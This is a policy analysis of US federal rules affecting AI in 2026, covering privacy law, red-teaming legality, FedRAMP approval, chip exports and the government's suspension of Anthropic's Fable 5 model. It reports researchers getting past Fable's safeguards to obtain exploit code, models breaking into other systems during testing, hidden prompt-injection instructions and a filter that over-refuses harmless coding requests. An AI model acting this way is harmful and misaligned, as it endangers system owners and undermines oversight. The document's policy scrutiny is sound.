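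The American Hospital Association supports this with figures on data breaches, which affected 27 million people in 2020 and 259 million in 2024. Most of the 2024 total came from one attack on Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical payments. HIPAA already applied to Change Healthcare, so extending the law to more vendors would not by itself prevent such a breach. The association also opposes a proposed HIPAA security rule that would require hospitals to restore their systems within 72 hours of an attack, because it considers the deadline technically impossible and potentially unsafe. It wants the new requirements to be voluntary.

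### Substance-use records

The American Hospital Association's most specific complaint about federal privacy law is about 42 CFR Part 2, which governs records from substance-use treatment programs. These programs generally need a patient's written consent to share records, even for treatment, while HIPAA doesn't require consent for that purpose. The association argues that the regulation forces hospitals to keep these records separate, making it harder to coordinate care and use AI tools.

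That complaint was stronger a few years ago. Congress brought the rules closer to HIPAA in 2020, and the Department of Health and Human Services issued a new regulation in 2024. A patient can now give one consent for all future treatment, payment and operations. A hospital that receives records under such a consent does not have to keep them separate and may generally share them again as HIPAA allows.

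Two differences remain. Patients still have to consent, so a hospital training a model may lack the records of those who refuse. The model may work less well for people with addictions as a result. Investigators and opposing lawyers also cannot use the records against a patient in court without the patient's consent or a special court order. A hospital therefore needs to know which records the rule covers, even if it stores them with its other records.

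The association wants Congress to remove the remaining differences. That would make the data easier to use, but people who fear prosecution or losing custody of a child might avoid treatment if the data were no longer protected in court. Congress could instead drop the separate consent for treatment and operations but keep the limits on using the data in legal proceedings, which would solve most of the problem that hospitals describe.

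### Testing models for abuse material

Developers test models by trying to make them misbehave, a practice called red teaming. The Chamber warned that laws against child sexual abuse material may deter developers from testing whether a model can produce it. It asked for a narrow exemption for tests meant to reduce child exploitation, "subject to appropriate governance protocols."

The Chamber has identified a real risk but cites the wrong sections. Section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires online services to report apparent abuse material, and section 2258E defines terms. The main risk comes from other sections:

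- **Section 2252A** bans knowingly possessing, receiving or distributing child pornography. The definition, in section 2256, includes computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from a real child and altered images of an identifiable child.
- **Section 1466A** bans producing or possessing obscene images of child sexual abuse, even if the child does not exist. Prosecutors have used it in a case about AI-generated images.

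If a test of an image model succeeds, the tester may therefore have committed a crime. Neither section has an exemption for safety research. Someone charged with possession has a defense if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, but that is little use to a company running thousands of tests. There is no well-known prosecution of a good-faith tester, but a company's lawyers are unlikely to approve work that relies on prosecutors choosing not to bring charges.

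Developers can also remove abuse images from training data and check that a model refuses a request without letting it generate anything. These methods reduce the risk, but they give weaker evidence of what a model could produce if someone got past its filters.

An exemption would also carry risks. Some generated images depict real children, and any collection of them could leak. The Chamber's proposal depends heavily on the tester's purpose, and an offender could easily claim to have the same one. In November 2025 the British government proposed a safer design in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. Ministers would authorize specific developers and child-safety organizations to test models, under conditions set in regulations. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, supported the change. Its reports of AI-generated material had risen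 from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025.

Congress does not appear to have enacted an equivalent. The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a Senate bill, would encourage developers to screen their training data for abuse images, but this would not remove the legal risk of testing a finished model. An exemption for authorized testers has perhaps the clearest safety benefit of all the changes respondents proposed to the rules on data.

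### How the government approves a system

Suppose a company sells online case-management software to federal agencies and wants to add an AI assistant that summarizes case files. Before an agency may use such a system, a senior official must grant an authorization to operate, a formal decision that the system is secure enough.

The agency first rates the harm that a breach would cause as low, moderate or high. It then selects security controls, such as encryption and limits on who can log in, from a catalog by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The company and the agency put the controls in place, an assessor tests them, and an agency official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The agency must then keep monitoring the system.

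The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is meant to keep agencies from repeating this work for the same cloud service. Under the traditional process, a company finds an agency to sponsor it, documents its security and hires an independent assessor. The sponsoring agency reviews the results and authorizes the service, and FedRAMP then checks the file and makes it available to other agencies. A service rated moderate must meet 323 security controls. By law, other agencies should presume that the assessment is adequate, but each still issues its own authorization to operate.

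The Defense Department adds its own requirements. Impact Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Level 5 covers more sensitive information of this kind, as well as unclassified national security systems. A company normally starts from a FedRAMP assessment, finds a sponsor within the department and shows that it meets extra controls, including limits on who may administer the system. Level 5 also requires separation from customers outside the federal government. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) reviews the evidence and grants a provisional authorization. The military unit that wants the service then makes its own decision.

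The Chamber reports that companies wait 8 to 12 months for approval at these levels. It gives no source and does not separate the time DISA spends on review from the time companies spend fixing problems. Still, by late 2026, a wait that long could leave the military with a model worse than several newer ones.

### Why an AI feature reopens the review

An authorization covers a defined set of computers, software and data flows. If the new assistant sends case files to another company's model, the data leaves the system that the assessor tested. The agency then needs to know who can read the files, how long the other company keeps them and whether it trains on them. The assistant may also follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document, and the original tests would not have covered that weakness.

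The Chamber complained that adding AI often triggers a full recertification. FedRAMP's traditional rules only required the company to analyze the change, have an assessor test the affected controls and get approval before going ahead. That could still take months, and a cautious agency might ask for more. The change is much smaller if the model runs inside a cloud service that the government has already approved for the same kind of data.

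The reviews exist because breaches of government systems can do lasting damage. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. The agency's inspector general had warned in 2014 that 11 of its major systems were running without a valid authorization.

But an authorization doesn't guarantee security. In 2023 Chinese hackers read State and Commerce Department email through an authorized Microsoft service. In 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department systems, a practice that years of reviews had failed to stop. These cases support the Chamber's argument that agencies should monitor systems continuously and rely less on occasional paperwork, but they give little reason to reduce scrutiny.

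The Chamber's request for temporary FedRAMP and DISA waivers is harder to defend. A waiver would remove the security check when a feature is new and its weaknesses are least understood. EPIC's objection about fairness to companies that had already paid to comply would also apply. Testing the feature without sensitive data would be safer.

### What FedRAMP 20x changed

The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, had begun to address many of these complaints before the Chamber wrote. In March 2025 it announced FedRAMP 20x, a new route to approval that replaces much of the written documentation with automated checks of whether security measures are working. Companies that use it do not need an agency sponsor, a requirement that had been a serious obstacle for newcomers. In August 2025 FedRAMP began giving priority to AI chat services for everyday use by federal workers.

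FedRAMP started the new route with low-impact systems and then extended it to moderate-impact ones, leaving high-impact systems for later. It planned to open the route widely during 2026 and eventually stop accepting new applications under the old route.

A separate reform matters more for the case-management company. FedRAMP's new process for significant changes lets a provider give notice instead of waiting for approval. FedRAMP treats an AI feature as a "transformative" change if it handles federal data in a new way, for instance by sending the data to another company or training on it. The provider must announce such a change at least 30 business days ahead, which gives agencies time to object or turn the feature off. This process is close to what the Chamber wanted and keeps most of the protection.

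FedRAMP has become faster, but only partly because of 20x. By July 2025 it had approved 114 services that fiscal year, more than twice as many as in all of the previous one. Nearly all of them went through the old process, after staff cleared a backlog. Under 20x, each agency must still grant its own authorization to operate, so an agency with few security staff can still be slow.

The Chamber also asked for security controls designed for AI. NIST had published a plan for such controls in August 2025, and the controls should give assessors a common list of what to test. That September, the Defense Department announced a replacement for its risk management process, with more automation and continuous monitoring.

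The department has approved AI at Level 5. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a site that offered its staff Google's Gemini for work with controlled unclassified information. But Google already ran an approved cloud. A start-up without one has to go through the full approval process or rent space from a larger company that may also be a competitor.

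## Rules written for AI: government use, chip exports and model releases

Some federal rules specifically target AI, limiting which AI government staff may use and agencies may buy, and which chips companies may export. In June 2026 the government also began to restrict the release of particular models, less than nine months after OSTP asked which rules were hindering AI.

### Bans on AI tools at work

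Some federal bodies did ban their workers from using AI, which was OSTP's one example of a direct hindrance. In September 2023 the Space Force told its staff to stop using web-based generative AI on government computers without specific approval, because it worried about the security of the data they entered. The Department of Agriculture banned outside generative AI tools that autumn. The House of Representatives, which makes its own rules, banned Microsoft's Copilot in March 2024 because it might send House data to cloud services the House had not approved.

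Agencies had reason to worry about employees using consumer chatbots, which often kept what people typed and could train on it. But blanket bans also stopped harmless uses, such as summarizing a public report. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI discouraged general bans and told agencies to restrict particular services after assessing their risks.

By the time OSTP asked, approved tools were replacing the bans. The Action Plan called for giving access to such tools to every federal employee whose work could benefit. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA) arranged for agencies to get ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude for $1. In September, the House announced that it would give staff Copilot, which it had previously banned. Several agencies did bar the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in early 2025, but that is the kind of targeted restriction Biden's order had recommended.

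### Conditions on what agencies use and buy

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the main rules for AI in government. Most of the requirements in its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. If the Department of Veterans Affairs wants a model to help decide disability claims, for example, it has to test the model first, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the staff who use it, keep human oversight and give veterans a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to bring their high-impact systems into compliance or stop using them. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system but has to report the waiver to OMB.

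These duties apply because the system is AI. They probably delay some projects. But most of them don't apply to an assistant that drafts emails, and the waiver covers hard cases, so it is difficult to call them a major hindrance.

A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchases. A vendor may not train commercial models on nonpublic government data without the agency's explicit consent, and contracts must make it practical for the agency to switch suppliers.

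President Trump added his own condition on the day the White House released the Action Plan, ordering agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. In its December 2025 memorandum M-26-04, OMB tells agencies to write this requirement into contracts and to collect basic documents from vendors, such as a description of the model and its acceptable-use policy. Large developers already publish most of these documents. The neutrality requirement is a greater risk for vendors, because there is no agreed test of neutrality and an agency that ends a contract over it can charge the vendor for removing the system.

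The government can also use its purchasing power to press developers to change their own rules. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in 2026 after the company refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. In March 2026 GSA proposed a contract clause that would allow the government any lawful use of the AI it buys.

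### Chip exports

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Exporting a chip that scores 4,800 or more requires a license. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, scores nearly 16,000. Some slower chips also require a license if their performance is high enough relative to their area. The requirement covers shipments to China and shipments anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China.

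The government has changed how strictly it applies its chip export limits several times. In April 2025 it began requiring a license for the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to stay under those limits, then allowed sales again that summer. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications for the more powerful H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would deny them.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended the license requirement to the whole world, with exemptions for 18 close partners and caps on how much computing power most other countries could buy. The rule also created the first controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. BIS argued that the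 rule would stifle innovation and insult the countries placed in its second tier. The Diffusion Rule probably fit OSTP's fourth category better than any other federal rule, but BIS had abandoned it four months before OSTP made its request.

The remaining controls didn't stop a Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's chips from renting them in a data center in another country. An interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, now requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

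The security case for chip export controls is that computing power limits what a developer can train, and that the strongest models can help an army or an intelligence service, especially with hacking. Some of the best evidence that the controls work comes from Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his problem was the chip embargo, not money. Moonshot, another Chinese lab, expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas computing entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

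Nvidia objects that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market and the money to catch up. The company took a $4.5 billion charge in one quarter of 2025 after the H20 restriction left it with chips it couldn't sell. Chinese models have stayed close behind American ones, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. That does not show that the controls failed, because without them the gap might have closed.

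The objection concerns chip sales more than American AI. A developer in Texas needs no export license to buy chips for a data center there, and while chips are scarce, it may get them more easily if fewer go abroad. The controls are written for AI and do block it, but mostly in China, as intended.

### The order of June 2, 2026

President Trump's order addresses frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. An earlier draft asked for up to 90 days of government review, which companies said would slow their releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Trump refused to sign a version on May 21, hours before the planned ceremony, reportedly after his former AI czar David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

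The final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of how well models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model." Developers cannot tell from the order whether a model is covered, because it contains no number or definition.

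A developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners," which the developer and the government choose together. The public may have to wait longer. The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The order's voluntary framework applies both to discussions about whether an unreleased model is covered and to access to that model. Breaking Defense (2026) argues that companies can't opt out of the NSA's testing, but this is true only in the sense that the NSA sets the threshold with or without their agreement.

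The framework is voluntary, but the law firm Ropes & Gray warned that if most large developers join, it may become the standard by which others judge a company that stays out. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues add that such a company could be less likely to win government contracts or be chosen as a trusted partner. The Congressional Research Service warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the government may miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part.

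### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations for defensive work.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

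The company later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and had it find several software flaws. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, removing Fable took away little that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere.

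Commerce acted under export control law, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of such powers against a specific frontier model. The law was an awkward fit because someone who asks Fable a question receives an answer, not the model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog notes that Commerce could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category for model weights came from the Diffusion Rule. The administration had withdrawn that rule a year earlier, giving up the clearest legal tool for restricting access to the models.

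The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again on June 26, and withdrew the controls on June 30. Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique over 99 percent of the time, but it also refuses more harmless coding requests. The company had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

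The shutdown interrupted automated work and led some companies to switch to cheaper Chinese models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on Fable's expected return. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason to build their own AI.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had a new model, GPT-5.6, ready that same month, and this time the government stepped in before the release. The Office of the National Cyber Director and OSTP itself asked the company to limit the model to approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

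OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners whose names it had shared with the government. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this arrangement the "long-term default," because it kept the best tools from users, including people defending computer systems. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer questions. The public got access on July 9.

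Nobody has identified a law that required OpenAI to wait. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the end of the limits reports that when news outlets said the administration had approved the launch, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted." That may be legally right, but OpenAI made its choice two weeks after Commerce had forced a competitor's best model off the market. According to Politico, as cited by Bove, Anthropic had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A company that knew this had good reason to think the government might enforce a request.

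Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described the result as an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules and no firm limits on state power. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) cites critics who add that a company has no published criteria to meet and no way to appeal. Ball's description fits the Fable case well. A license normally comes with an application, a standard and a decision that a court can review, and Anthropic had little of this when it shut Fable down.

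### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August and presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others at the White House, but decided not to publish it. Nolan reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk, though someone familiar with the briefing said neither term had a clear definition. During the review, the developer's own staff may have only limited access to the model.

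The framework does not appear to cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That spares their developers a delay, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. The framework also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most.

Critics who want less regulation and critics who want more both objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime." Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, argued that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only technology companies know what is in it. There is a good reason to keep the cyber tests secret, since publishing them could show attackers which capabilities to look for, but it does not apply to deadlines, appeals or the list of trusted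 partners. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classified the testing process but not the framework.

### The case for waiting

In their comment to OSTP, Fruits and colleagues gave the most developed argument against writing rules for AI at this stage. It has four steps:

1. AI has so many possible uses that nobody knows its main risks yet. A rule written now will probably prohibit some good uses and miss some real harms.
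2. Rules are hard to reverse. Companies cannot recover what they spend on compliance, and a bad rule has no competitor to replace it.
3. Existing laws on fraud, discrimination and unsafe products already cover most of the harms.
4. Waiting therefore preserves the option of writing a better rule later, with evidence.

Suppose a rule has an unrecoverable cost of 10 and an even chance of preventing either harm worth 30 or nothing. Adopting it now is worth 5 on average (half of 30, minus 10). If a year's wait would reveal whether the rule would help, the government could adopt it only in that case, which is worth 10 on average (half the net benefit of 20). But if the danger is real, some harm happens during that year. Waiting is better only if that harm is less than 10.

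The argument therefore depends on how much damage can occur while the government waits and whether it learns anything by waiting. Fruits and colleagues say much more about harm from bad rules than about irreversible harm from AI. They cite a 1974 article by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, but it supports caution about development rather than about rules. The article is about wild land, where development was the irreversible step and uncertainty was a reason to hold back.

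They cite commercial spaceflight as a precedent. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from regulating the safety of passengers on private spacecraft until companies had more experience, unless a serious incident occurred. Companies had to tell passengers the risks in writing and get their consent. Fruits and colleagues credit this policy with helping to produce reusable rockets and private space stations.

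The comparison between spaceflight and AI has weaknesses. Space passengers had agreed to the risk of flying without passenger safety rules, and the FAA kept its power to license launches in order to protect everyone else. A hospital hit by an AI-assisted cyberattack has not agreed to any such risk. Reusable rockets also developed largely by carrying satellites and cargo, which the ban on those rules did not affect. Congress has repeatedly extended the ban, most recently to 2028, so delaying regulation can be hard to reverse too.

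The events of 2026 weaken the first and third steps. Some risks are no longer speculative. Nolan reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during testing. Breaking into computers was already illegal, but the law did not prevent these incidents. The second step holds up better because the government lifted its improvised restrictions within weeks, while Congress would have needed far longer to repeal a bad statute.

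But Fruits and colleagues compared only a rule now with a better rule later. In June, with no law on frontier models, the government instead used export powers written for other purposes, and companies had no standard to plan around. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) offers a version of the argument that addresses this problem better. It also advises against overregulation in the short term, but proposes using the time to build the government's capacity to act. An agency with its own experts and a settled procedure might have tested the Amazon report before cutting off Fable.

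### Proposals for binding rules

After the shutdown, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but asked for a statute setting out a "transparent, fair, clear" process. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would put oversight of frontier models under civilian leadership. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argued that this work should not be done inside the national security agencies, where the public can't question it.

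Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed a law for frontier labs with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. It would let the government block dangerous training as well as releases. He opposes a general pause, but a lab would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

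Such a law would meet both parts of OSTP's definition of a direct hindrance, since it would target AI and slow it on purpose. Amodei argues that without it, the labs may build systems faster than anyone can learn to control them.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning that a company is using regulation to protect itself from competition, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is fair because compliance has fixed costs that a company of Anthropic's size can absorb more easily than a newcomer, which is also one of Fruits and colleagues' main points. A bill that Anthropic had circulated privately gave critics more grounds for criticism. Safety advocates found it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

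But the charge isn't enough reason to reject the proposal. Amodei's waiting period would delay Anthropic's own models, and small developers would be exempt as long as the law covered only frontier models. The existing framework is more open to capture, because the largest companies discuss its terms with officials in private and their smaller competitors cannot read those terms. A new law would most burden a challenger that had just reached the frontier, because it would take on every duty at once with far fewer staff.
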